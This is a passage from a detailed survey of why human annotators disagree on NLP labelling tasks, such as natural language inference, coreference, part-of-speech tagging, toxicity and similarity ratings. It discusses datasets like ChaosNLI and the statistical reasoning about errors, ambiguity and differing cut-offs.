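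The 20% figure is a rough estimate of how often people form two camps. Two Gaussians of equal weight and spread merge into one broad peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A mixture may also use a second component because ratings have piled up at one end of the slider, which a single Gaussian fits badly. But the cut-off of 0.2 also excludes camps that contain less than a fifth of the raters.

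Even two clear peaks wouldn't show that there are two valid answers, because many people can make the same mistake. In the example of the 48 delegates, people who got the arithmetic wrong would gather at one end of the slider and everyone else at the other. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test rules out only noise in which errors scatter evenly around the truth.

### A hundred labels per item

A year later, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) kept the usual three NLI labels but collected 100 annotations per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI (Bowman and colleagues' dataset of photo captions) and 1,599 from Williams and colleagues' MNLI. Another 1,532 items come from a different task, in which annotators read about two events and choose which of two explanations better connects them.

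Nie and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to judge label quality. Instead, they tested workers on items where more than 95% of 50 people had chosen the same label. An NLI worker had to get five of these right to start and then reach 75% on ten or twelve more. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the system blocked anyone who fell below 75% or missed four in a row. About 40% of people failed the entry test, and the later checks removed 14%.

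The workers who remained chose the expected label on about 92% of the easy items, so they gave an unexpected answer about once in every twelve checks. Slips could therefore explain a minority of six or seven labels in a hundred, but not the new annotators' 50 to 50 split between entailment and neutral on one SNLI pair. The premise described someone gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis was "The person is falling to safety with the parachute".

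For some items, the hundred labels showed that the original vote was misleading. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five labels were entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones were neutral. If only 7% of people would choose entailment, three or more out of five would do so about three times in a thousand. That is rare for any one pair, but Nie and colleagues took their items from SNLI's development set, which has about 10,000 pairs. One of the original five labels also came from the worker who wrote the hypothesis and may have meant it to follow from the premise.

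Nie and colleagues also asked a separate group to give another 100 labels per item to 200 items from each part of the dataset. On the SNLI items, the majority choices of the two groups matched 94% of the time, but the new group matched the original gold label only 77.5% of the time. On the MNLI items, the figures were 86% and 66%.

The splits were similar too. Nie and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0, for identical label distributions, to 1. It averaged 0.061 on the SNLI items and 0.070 on the MNLI items. By a rough calculation, two random samples of 100 people from the same population would differ by about that much by chance.

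This is strong evidence that the splits are reproducible, at least among online workers who pass the same entry test. But a split can recur even when one side is wrong, as with the colour-blind annotators, so the match between the two groups doesn't explain why people differed.

### How often the majority changed

The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the original five labels agreed, so these rates don't apply to the datasets as a whole. The changes they found affect 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one. Those are minimum figures, because some of the items they didn't relabel might have changed as well.

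The original annotators needn't have been careless for so many majorities to change. Suppose an item has only two plausible labels, a share *p* of people favour the first, and a smaller share *q* = 1 − *p* favour the second. If five people divide three to two, the chance that the three are on the less popular side is

$$\frac{p^2q^3}{p^3q^2+p^2q^3}=q$$

If 30% of people would choose the less popular label for an item, a three-to-two vote picks that label 30% of the time. Chance in which annotators were selected would alone produce change rates like those in ChaosNLI if, on average, about a quarter to a third of people favored the less popular label.

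The selection also affects how divided the items look. Entropy averages 0.80 in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. It averaged only 0.31 in a pilot study by Nie and colleagues, who collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had all agreed. Choi (2026) reanalysed the SNLI and MNLI parts in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* and limited every conclusion to low-agreement items for this reason. Choi also found 28 items on which the leading labels tied, so even a hundred annotators don't always produce a majority.

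Nie and colleagues relabelled the whole development set for the task about explanations, so its results better represent an unselected dataset. The entropies form a U shape, with many items near full agreement, many close to an even split, and fewer in between. The majority label differed from the original for 10.6% of items, though each item had only one original label.

A team that wants to measure disagreement may not need a hundred labels per item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on between 3 and 100 of ChaosNLI's labels for each item. About ten labels gave most of the benefit for predicting the share of people who would choose each label, while predicting which items would divide people most took between 20 and 50. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far an item's ratings fall into opposing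 camps, reports little gain in precision beyond about 20 annotators. These numbers depend on the task, but they suggest that a team with a fixed budget could often study five times as many items by collecting 20 labels for each instead of 100.

### Ratings with a single peak

Annotators don't split into opposing groups on every task. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, a dataset built from everyday events and their possible consequences. In one item, the premise is that a drought occurred in the region, and the hypothesis is that the crops perished. The hypotheses are more or less likely given their premises, but never certain. Between 25 and 30 people rated each of the 210 items from 0 to 100, after practising on five examples with feedback.

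Kamath and colleagues tested whether each item's ratings had more than one peak and found no statistically significant evidence of this for any item. They suggest that people understood these items in the same way and differed only in how likely they thought the outcome was.

The result is striking, but the test may have missed some real extra peaks, partly because each item had fewer than 30 ratings. At the 5% level used, a perfectly calibrated test would wrongly report extra peaks in about ten of 210 items that each have one peak. This test reported none, which suggests that it is cautious about reporting them. Ratings can also form a single peak when an item has two readings, if the hypothesis is about equally likely under both.

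The ratings were repeatable. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. For another group, who saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. Disagreement was therefore as reproducible here as in ChaosNLI, even though the annotators showed no sign of dividing into camps.

Results for sentence similarity are comparable. In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) had four professional annotators score about 15,000 pairs of Chinese sentences from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). They then collected 15 more scores for each of the 6,051 pairs on which the first four differed most. They stopped at 15 because, in a trial on 200 pairs, the average score and the spread had roughly settled by then.

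Like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Wang and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a mixture. The mixture fitted better for 83% of the 2,000 contentious pairs they used as a test set, but only 11.3% had a second component with a weight of at least 0.2. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from small adjustments to the shape of one main group, so a better fit does not reliably show that people have split into separate groups.

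Pairs chosen for disagreement had fewer substantial second components than Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, which were not chosen for it. This may be partly because a second group is harder to detect among 19 scores than among 39. How the pairs were selected also matters. The standard deviation of the chosen pairs' scores averaged 0.76 among the first four annotators but only 0.42 among the next 15, so some pairs had probably looked contentious because one or two of the first four gave unusual scores.

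The tasks also differ in how people are likely to use the scale. Any point on it can be a sensible rating of similarity, or of how likely it is that a drought killed the crops. Kamath and colleagues point out that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters mostly used the two ends and the middle of the slider. This could reflect the sentences, but the instructions may have encouraged it, because their three worked examples put the slider at the far right, the far left and the centre.

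### One belief, different cut-offs

People often choose different labels even though their ratings often have one peak. One explanation is that they share roughly the same uncertain belief but differ on how sure they must be before choosing a label.

Kamath and colleagues give the example of an accident on the highway, followed by the hypothesis that traffic was worse than usual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every annotator thinks the hypothesis is 70% likely. They would give nearly the same answer on a slider, but with three labels they have to choose between entailment and neutral. The ChaosNLI instructions define entailment as "definitely correct", but annotators who feel uncertain are also told to pick the best category. One person might choose entailment for anything over 60%, while another would want 95%. If 60 of 100 annotators have a cut-off below 70% and the other 40 have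 one above it, the item splits 60 to 40, even though they all understood the sentence and agree on how likely the hypothesis is.

In practice, both beliefs and cut-offs vary. Suppose that beliefs about an item follow a bell curve with mean *μ<sub>b</sub>* and standard deviation *σ<sub>b</sub>*, and that cut-offs follow another with mean *μ<sub>t</sub>* and standard deviation *σ<sub>t</sub>*. If the two are unrelated, the share of people whose belief exceeds their cut-off, and who therefore choose entailment, is

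$$P(\text{entailment})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_b-\mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_t^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the average belief be 70 and the average cut-off 65. If everyone has the same belief and cut-offs have a standard deviation of 20, the share is 60%. It is also 60% if everyone has the same cut-off and beliefs have a standard deviation of 20, or if the standard deviations are 12 and 16. Labels on this one item can't tell these cases apart, however many people provide them.

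A slider can help, because ratings would bunch together in the first case and spread out in the second. But this works only if people use the slider in the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled their ratings to remove personal habits. Kamath and colleagues chose not to, reasoning that someone who never goes above 95 may never be completely sure.

There is good evidence that individuals hold the graded beliefs this explanation requires. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine AI tests, on topics such as irony and moral judgement, replaced the usual multiple-choice answers with sliders, and asked people how confident they were in each rating. Many ratings fell well away from either end of the scale, and people were often highly confident in them, so a middling rating didn't simply mean "I don't know".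 One item asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. Ratings averaged 69 out of 100, while the test's official answer was "unsupportive".

There is less direct evidence about cut-offs. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that annotators choose neutral when they find no strong enough reason for either of the other labels, with each annotator judging what counts as strong enough. They note that in ChaosNLI's SNLI and MNLI items, neutral is the most common label when fewer than 80% of annotators agree and the least common when all of them do. Varying cut-offs would produce this pattern, since neutral has a boundary on each side.

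HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, shows a similar pattern. Its annotators choose between normal, offensive and hate speech. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), they disagreed about 68% of the test posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. In 43% of the posts with any disagreement, annotators were split only between offensive and hate speech. The paper takes this as a sign that people draw the line of severity in different places. That is plausible, but people may also define hate speech differently. For example, someone who thinks hate speech must target a group could find a personal insult extremely severe and still label it offensive.

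Different cut-offs can't easily explain every split. In one MNLI item in ChaosNLI, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Choi lists the labels as 25 entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. If all the annotators thought the hypothesis equally likely, about a quarter of them would have to consider that likelihood high enough for entailment and another quarter low enough for contradiction. More likely, some took "can be" to hint that many offices aren't helpful, while others took the premise as general praise.

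Nighojkar and colleagues therefore distinguish an item that gives no strong reason for entailment or contradiction from one that gives strong reasons for both. Averaging hides this difference, because if half the raters put the slider at 0 and half at 100, the average is 50, which none of them believes. In their tests of irony and of reasoning about imaginary worlds, Ying and colleagues found some items that people confidently rated near opposite ends of the scale. They had only about ten ratings per item, so the exact shape of any one split is uncertain.

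When annotators disagree because they use different cut-offs, both labels can be correct if the instructions don't specify a cut-off, as with "many" in the stadium example. If the instructions require a likelihood of at least 90% for entailment, the 60 people who chose entailment for the traffic example applied the wrong standard.

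## Sorting disputed items by hand

Once a team knows which items its annotators disagree on, it can read those items and try to work out what caused each disagreement. Researchers have done this for inference, offensive language and chatbot answers. Grammar is a good place to start because most people would expect it to have one right answer.

### Adjective or noun?

Part-of-speech tagging means marking each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. In "Noam likes social media", "social" could be an adjective describing "media" or the first half of a compound noun, like "news" in "news media". In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) say there is some linguistic reason for either tag, though they don't claim that both are equally good.

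In one study, people with linguistics degrees tagged newspaper text, tweets and transcribed speech, using 12 possible tags and no guidelines for hard cases. They confused the same pairs of tags in all three kinds of text, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.87. When 177 online workers did the tagging, they confused similar pairs, although the correlation with the linguists was lower, at 0.49 for newspaper text. The pattern is too regular to come from random slips, but it could come from mistakes that many people tend to make.

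To check for mistakes, Plank and colleagues searched newspaper text for words that had different tags in different places, even though the surrounding words were the same. Three linguists with PhDs then judged whether each tag was plausible in each context. They considered only about 20% of the conflicting tags to be errors. Since annotators agreed about most words, errors made up less than 2% of all tags.

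Plank and colleagues also showed ten of the hard cases to nine members of a linguistics faculty, who disagreed about the right analysis in eight of them. The linguists need not have been deeply divided, because one dissenter is enough for a disagreement. If each linguist had a one-in-six chance of preferring a second analysis, all nine would agree on only about two cases in ten.

Calling a tag "plausible" is also a fairly weak claim, since a plausible tag can still be the worse choice. Some of these disagreements exist only because the annotators had no guidelines. If a project ruled that "social" in "social media" is an adjective, "noun" would become an error. Plank and colleagues object that such rules favour one linguistic theory over another, and that models trained on the data would pick up the same bias.

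### Engines, boxcars and fairy tales

In coreference annotation, people mark which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. For *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered* (2005), Poesio and Artstein gave 18 students a dialogue about moving goods by rail. One speaker wants to "send engine E2 off with a boxcar to Corning to pick up oranges" and adds that "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". Students who found a phrase ambiguous could link it to more than one earlier phrase. For the first "it", nine marked both the engine and the boxcar, six marked only the engine, and three marked only the boxcar.

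Half the students therefore noticed the ambiguity. If they had all had to choose one answer, the nine who saw both readings would have looked just like people who saw only one. But asking annotators to flag ambiguity isn't enough to find it, because many people settle on one reading without noticing the other. That may be especially common when the choice doesn't matter, as in this example, where the engine and the boxcar are travelling together and will both be in Corning.

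Poesio and Artstein counted 35 careless or mistaken judgements among the 1,296 in the first half of the dialogue, or 2.7%. One example was linking "the boxcar at Elmira" to the town of Elmira. They attributed all the other disagreements to genuine ambiguity, which is a strong conclusion, since they counted only obvious mistakes. If a student lost track of the conversation and chose a wrong but plausible phrase, that error would have been counted as ambiguity.

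A much larger project suggests that mistakes can be far more common. *A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation* (Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2019) describes data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide whether a highlighted phrase refers to something already mentioned, and if so, what. Players also vote on one another's answers. The game collected about 20 judgements for each of 108,000 phrases, and 64.3% of the phrases received more than one interpretation.

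Two experts then went through two fairy tales from the game, *Little Red Cap* and *The Robber Bridegroom*. Players had disagreed about nearly three-quarters of the phrases, but the experts considered only about 9% of all phrases ambiguous. The interface or the annotation scheme caused problems with roughly another 10%. Players made at least one error on almost every phrase. Ambiguity accounted for about one disagreement in eight.

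Poesio and colleagues compare this with OntoNotes, a widely used dataset in which two annotators labelled each text and disagreed about roughly 20% of phrases. An earlier analysis attributed 31% of those disagreements to ambiguity, 25% to annotator error, 36.5% to limits of the annotation scheme and 7.5% to the interface. By that count, around 7% of phrases in OntoNotes were ambiguous. This is close to the figure for the fairy tales, even though players disagreed almost four times as often as the OntoNotes annotators.

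Much of that difference could come from the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of making a careless mistake on any phrase. Two annotators will both avoid mistakes on 81% of phrases, but twelve will all avoid them on only 28%. The share of items with any disagreement is therefore a poor measure of ambiguity, because it grows with each added annotator.

Agreement also depends on the annotators' skill. Chamberlain, Poesio and Kruschwitz, in *Phrase Detectives Corpus 1.0 Crowdsourced Anaphoric Coreference*, report kappa scores of 0.88 to 0.93 between experts on an earlier version of the data, while the crowd's scores started at 0.52. Still, Poesio and colleagues think 9% is too low. An earlier study by Poesio and Artstein put the share of ambiguous phrases at 42.6% when it included words like "that" referring to a whole plan or stretch of conversation.

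Annotators can disagree about a word's meaning without making a mistake or misunderstanding anything, because several dictionary senses may fit at once. In "She read the paper on the train" (an invented example), "paper" could mean the printed object or the articles in it. Readers don't need to choose, but annotators who must pick one sense may disagree. One solution is to combine the senses into a broader one. Poesio and Artstein point out that this works for related senses but not for unrelated ones, as no useful sense of "bank" covers both rivers and money. Another solution is to have annotators rate how well each sense fits, as in Katrin Erk and Diana McCarthy's 2009 work on graded word senses. An annotator can then give both senses of "paper" a high score, which removes the apparent disagreement.

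### Ten categories for inference

For NLI, Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, which has a hundred labels for each pair, and noted anything that might have made annotators disagree. They sorted these possible causes into ten categories in three groups: uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits.

| Group | Category | Possible source of disagreement | Pairs out of 450 | Share of those pairs on which at least 80 of 100 people agreed |
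|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | A word has several senses or leaves something open, like "many" | 124 | 18% |
| Sentence meaning | Implicature | One sentence suggests something without stating it | 24 | 13% |
| Sentence meaning | Presupposition | The premise takes something for granted | 12 | 0% |
| Sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | The hypothesis is likely but not certain | 165 | 13% |
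| Sentence meaning | Imperfection | A sentence has typos or is only a fragment | 22 | 23% |
| Guidelines | Coreference | The sentences may or may not be about the same person, thing or event | 75 | 15% |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | It is unclear what time the hypothesis is about | 12 | 25% |
| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | The hypothesis is a question | 15 | 20% |
| Annotators | Accommodating added content | People overlook a small addition in the hypothesis | 51 | 25% |
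| Annotators | High overlap | People choose entailment because the sentences share many words | 8 | 0% |

The counts add up to more than 450 because a pair can belong to several categories.

In one example of implicature, from a travel guide, the premise says that some of the most authentic papyrus is on sale at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo, and the hypothesis says that this is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. Three of MNLI's original five annotators chose contradiction and two chose neutral. "Some" usually suggests "not all", so a reader may infer that other places sell authentic papyrus too. But this inference isn't part of the literal meaning, because a person can say "Some students came. In fact, all came" without contradiction.

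In a coreference example, the premise says that Jahangir's wife, Nur Jahan, built something for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is "Nur Jahan's husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister." Out of 100 people, 24 chose entailment, 45 neutral and 31 contradiction. The label is contradiction if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, and neutral if her father and husband could have held the office at different times.

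Neither assumption supports the 24 entailment labels. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that some annotators may have overlooked the added content, and a few may have mixed up the two men. Anyone who knew that Jahangir was the emperor would also have had a reason unrelated to coreference to choose contradiction. The category explains part of the split, and the rest probably has other causes.

Probabilistic enrichment is the largest category. In one example, somebody says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. The labels were 63 entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. A nod probably means he agrees, but it might not, so annotators may split over how sure they need to be to choose entailment, as in the traffic example.

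How much disagreement counts as ambiguity depends heavily on whether such pairs are included. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that researchers should concentrate on ambiguity in the text, partly because Jiang and de Marneffe found the categories under sentence meaning to be the most common. But Jayaweera and Dorr count probabilistic enrichment as ambiguity. Jiang and de Marneffe distinguish uncertainty about how to interpret a sentence from uncertainty about the world, and Sir James's nod is an example of the second, since everyone can understand the sentence the same way and still not know what he thinks. If ambiguity means that a text has several readings, most of the largest category isn't ambiguous.

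A few pairs have no correct label. When annotators compared "Where is art?" with "What is the place of virtue?", 59 chose neutral, 40 contradiction and one entailment. Questions are neither true nor false, and the instructions didn't explain how one question could contradict another. Jiang and de Marneffe think that people relied on whether the words looked related. Dataset builders could fix this with a better rule or by leaving the pair out, but not by collecting more labels.

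### Offensive comments and chatbot answers

Sandri and colleagues (2023) sorted disagreements about offensive language into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Xu and Jurgens report that Sandri's team found subjectivity was the main source, driven by personal bias and task design. If task design contributes, a better question might reduce some of this disagreement, even if people's values stayed the same.

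Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked annotators for more than a yes or no. Three people read each Reddit comment in its thread. If they thought it might be toxic and implied something harmful, they described the main implication by answering questions about whom it concerned, whether it was about a person's behaviour or nature, and so on. For a small set of English comments, the annotators then went back over their disagreements and sorted them into five kinds:

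- errors, which the annotators could correct
- compatible answers, where different answers were all correct
- consequences of an earlier disagreement, as when two people chose different targets and so answered the later questions differently
- subjective disagreements, where people saw the comment differently but accepted each other's answers as valid
- a remainder that fitted none of these

In one comment, the writer doubts that an earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment and accuses President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded that Muslim Turks suffer harm, another that Erdoğan behaves badly, and a third that his government does. The comment can imply all three. The annotators seemed to disagree mainly because the instructions limited each of them to one main implication.

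All three annotators gave the same answer for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Correcting errors and counting compatible answers as agreement raised the figure to at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. No more than 9% of answers to any question fit none of these categories, and in those cases annotators usually rejected another person's interpretation altogether.

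These results cover only 47 of the 499 English comments. Schouten and colleagues limited the analysis to comments where the annotators agreed on the first four questions, one of which was whether the comment might be toxic. Agreement on that question was modest, with a kappa of 0.35 in English, so the analysis leaves out what may be the most important disagreements. The annotators also knew each other's answers when they sorted them, and some may have been reluctant to call a colleague's answer wrong.

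"Subjective" also means something different here. Schouten and colleagues say these disagreements usually came from different interpretations of the comment. For example, annotators disagreed about whether one comment criticised Israel or its supporters. That is closer to ambiguity than to a difference in values, so the two studies may not have found the same thing, even though both report a lot of subjectivity.

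People also disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, a judgement that developers use to train language models. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Michael Zhang and colleagues, sorts the reasons for disagreement into ten categories in four groups: unclear requests, the style of the answers, refusals to answer, and annotation errors. Suppose a user writes "Tell me about Mercury", and one answer describes the planet while the other describes the metal. Annotators may choose differently because they guess differently what the user meant, which the user could easily clear up. If both answers describe the planet but one is much longer, annotators may prefer different lengths, and knowing what the user meant wouldn't make them agree.

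### Possible causes and actual causes

Most of these categories come from researchers reading items that other people have labelled, so they describe what could have caused a disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe say it is hard to be certain what annotators had in mind. They put Sir James's nod under probabilistic enrichment, but someone may have chosen neutral because "it" could refer to different things in the two sentences, and only that annotator could say whether this was the reason. The ToxiREX annotators could at least draw on their memory of what they had meant.

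Experts don't always agree on the causes either. The researcher who developed the NLI categories trained a second, and both had graduate training in linguistics. On 110 pairs that both sorted, their agreement (alpha) was 0.69, with partial credit for overlapping answers. They kept only the categories both had chosen for a pair, dropping 40 individual choices. This makes the final list more reliable but could remove real causes that only one of them noticed.

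A possible cause of disagreement often has little effect. In one pair, the premise is that technological advances come in waves, and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. Not all technology is electronic, yet 82 out of 100 people chose entailment. The effect of added content also varies widely between pairs. Almost everyone ignored "said the report" in the example about hospital beds, but only 32 out of 100 people chose entailment when the hypothesis added "American" to "history", and only 7 did when it added "all year round" to a claim about hiring windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people ignore an addition more readily when it isn't part of the main point.

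Some disagreements have no visible cause. Among the first 400 pairs, Jiang and de Marneffe found 11 that fitted none of their categories. In one, the premise is "you can't do that in a skirt" and the hypothesis is "You can do anything in a skirt." This looks like a clear contradiction, but 26 out of 100 people chose another label. They may have been careless, or they may have seen a reading that the researchers missed.

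On average, 84 out of 100 people agreed on those 11 pairs, compared with 58 to 68 for the pairs in each of the ten categories. This is some evidence that the categories pick out features that matter, but it is weaker because the researcher who developed them started by looking at pairs with especially high or low agreement. The sample also leaves out pairs that the original annotators agreed on, and probabilistic enrichment may be just as common among those.

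Plank and colleagues tried to train a program to tell errors from hard cases using only the form of the words. On data with equal numbers of each, its F1 score for errors, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, was about 70%. They concluded that learning to detect errors was often not worth the effort when errors are so much rarer than hard cases.

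### Negation, quantifiers and monotonicity

Researchers can avoid relying on their own impressions by choosing a feature in advance, using a program to find it, and checking whether people disagree more when it is present. Choi did this for all 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. The program searched for words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which affect what follows from a sentence.

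The main feature was monotonicity, which describes whether a sentence stays true when a more general or more specific word replaces part of it. If some dogs bark, then some animals bark, so the position of "dogs" is upward monotone, meaning that a more general word keeps the sentence true. If no dogs bark, then no puppies bark, though other animals might, so the position is downward monotone. In "most dogs bark", neither kind of replacement is guaranteed to keep the sentence true.

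People often check an inference by asking whether the hypothesis describes the same situation in more general terms. This usually works in upward sentences but can fail in the others, so annotators might disagree more about the others. But words like "not" and "only" make the logic more explicit, which could leave less room for different interpretations.

Choi found slightly more disagreement about the 555 hypotheses that weren't purely upward than about the other 2,558. In a random pair with one hypothesis from each group, the one that wasn't purely upward would have the higher entropy about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. This is partly because MNLI has more of these hypotheses than SNLI and more disagreement in general. In a model that accounted for the dataset, sentence length and grammatical complexity, the difference in entropy was only about 0.03 bits.

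The effect may be even smaller. Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand and estimated that the program had wrongly flagged about one in nine of those it didn't classify as upward. In one case it treated "little" in "little children" as meaning "not much". Random errors of this kind would hide part of a real effect. But if the errors fell mostly on the pairs with the most disagreement, they could account for nearly all of the measured effect, so Choi considers its size uncertain.

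These features only weakly predict the entropy of individual pairs. Monotonicity explained between 3.3% and 3.6% of the variation in entropy, and a model with 20 features, including counts of negations and quantifiers, explained 5%. Given one pair with above-median entropy and one with below-median entropy, a similar model would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

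The kind of disagreement did not seem to change either. Other researchers had collected annotators' explanations for 498 of the pairs and checked for errors. Choi found no detectable difference between upward and other hypotheses in the share of errors, or in how often people gave reasons involving logic or general knowledge.

Formal features may still matter a great deal in particular cases. The program records whether a word like "only" appears in the hypothesis, but not whether the answer depends on it. In the papyrus example it does, since the hypothesis would follow easily if it said just that the Pharaonic Village sells authentic papyrus. In another pair, the same word might not affect the answer, and averaging the two pairs would make its effect look small. These features might also explain a larger or smaller share of the variation in a set of pairs not selected for disagreement.

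## Changing the context, the instructions or the wording

Reading a disputed item can suggest why annotators disagree about it. Researchers can test that explanation by changing one part of the task, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether agreement increases. If annotators disagreed because they lacked information, supplying it should increase agreement. If the instructions were too loose, stricter ones should help, and if a sentence had two readings, rewriting it to allow only one should help too.

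If annotators disagree about whom the comment "What an idiot" refers to, showing them the previous comment should settle it. Extra context would do little to resolve disagreement about a plain insult to a politician, because everyone already understands what it means.

The results of such experiments need careful interpretation, though. A rule that every insult is toxic would make annotators agree about both comments, regardless of why they had disagreed before. And if extra context doesn't reduce disagreement, it may have been the wrong context.

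### Words, sentences and paragraphs

One objection to the studies of inference is that annotators see two sentences without context and have to imagine it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether more context would increase agreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made a hypothesis from each by swapping one word for a related one, such as a more general term or an opposite. Annotators saw only the two words, the two sentences, or the hypothesis with the whole paragraph containing the original sentence.

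People agreed less when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, raters shown only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, the larger group of raters leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people give single words the same default meanings, while a paragraph gives them more to reason about, including what the writer means.

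Paragraphs also take more effort to read, and tired or hurried raters would give more scattered ratings even if they all understood the text the same way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's comparison between one peak and several partly addresses this, since random scatter should widen a single peak without creating a second. The advantage of allowing extra peaks rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs. This is fair evidence that people's interpretations diverged more with sentences than with words, but extra reading effort alone could explain the further rise in variance with paragraphs.

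The rescaling may also matter because it gives each worker's ratings in a batch the same overall variance. If a paragraph makes the answers to different items more alike, for example by making most hypotheses neutral, rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain. The variance between workers on an item could then rise even if they disagree no more than before.

Variance also can't show whether context makes each person surer of their own answer. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured this separately by asking people for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range means that the person is unsure. Disagreement between annotators *i* and *j* depends on how little their ranges overlap:

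$$d_{ij} = w_j - o_{ij}$$

Here *o<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of *i*'s range that lies inside *j*'s, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the width of *j*'s range as a share of the scale. The formula includes the width because wide ranges overlap more by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranges of 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.6 give a score of −0.3, while two ranges of that width that don't overlap give 0.2.

Workers rated the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussions, with or without the comment each one answered. Others rated how closely related the words in 50 pairs were, with or without example sentences. In both tasks, context narrowed the ranges people gave, but disagreement rose slightly, by about 2% for the word pairs and 3.5% for the comments. Chen and Zhang suggest that once people knew what a comment was responding to, they may have found new reasons to disagree about what counts as toxic.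 That is plausible, but only five people rated each item in each condition, and neither increase was statistically significant at the 1% level Chen and Zhang set in advance.

### From a caption to a photograph

The premises in SNLI are photo captions, and the original photographs should supply a lot of information that the captions leave out. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) replaced the captions with the photographs for VariNLI-VE, a dataset of 225 pairs that SNLI records as neutral. Five people judged each hypothesis from the caption and later, after other items, from the photograph. Each time, they chose a label, gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Because the same people judged both versions, differences between groups of annotators can't explain the changes.

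| Change from caption to photograph | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Less disagreement | 63 |
| More disagreement | 85 |
| Same amount of disagreement, but over different labels | 22 |
| Everyone moved together from one label to another | 27 |
| No change in the labels | 28 |

Average entropy was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 with photographs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15, so there is no clear change.

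Comparing 63 with 85 is slightly biased against the photographs. Neutral is an easy choice when a caption leaves something out, and all five annotators agreed on 105 of the captions. For those pairs, disagreement could only stay at zero or rise. It fell for just over half of the other 120. Nobody judged the same caption twice, so it is unclear how many of the changes would have happened without the photographs. With five annotators, one changed answer is often enough to count as more or less disagreement.

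A photograph doesn't always help people agree. For example, one caption reads "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. From the caption, all five people chose neutral. From the photograph, two still chose neutral, two chose contradiction and one chose entailment. One person who chose contradiction explained that the man was clearly shooting, not posing. The person who chose entailment did so because the man was hunting. People could see what the man was doing, but they paid attention to different parts of the hypothesis.

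In another pair, a dog plays with a football and the hypothesis is that the dog is happy. Three people chose neutral and two chose entailment, and each gave the same answer when they were also shown the photograph. They disagreed about whether playing is enough evidence of happiness, and seeing the dog play didn't resolve that.

New information can also replace one cause of disagreement with another. A third caption describes two large black dogs snarling at each other but doesn't give their breed, and the hypothesis calls them pitbulls. When shown the photograph, two annotators accepted the dogs as pitbulls, two chose contradiction and one chose neutral. The annotators were as divided as before, but now they mainly needed to know what a pitbull looks like, which is a matter of difficulty.

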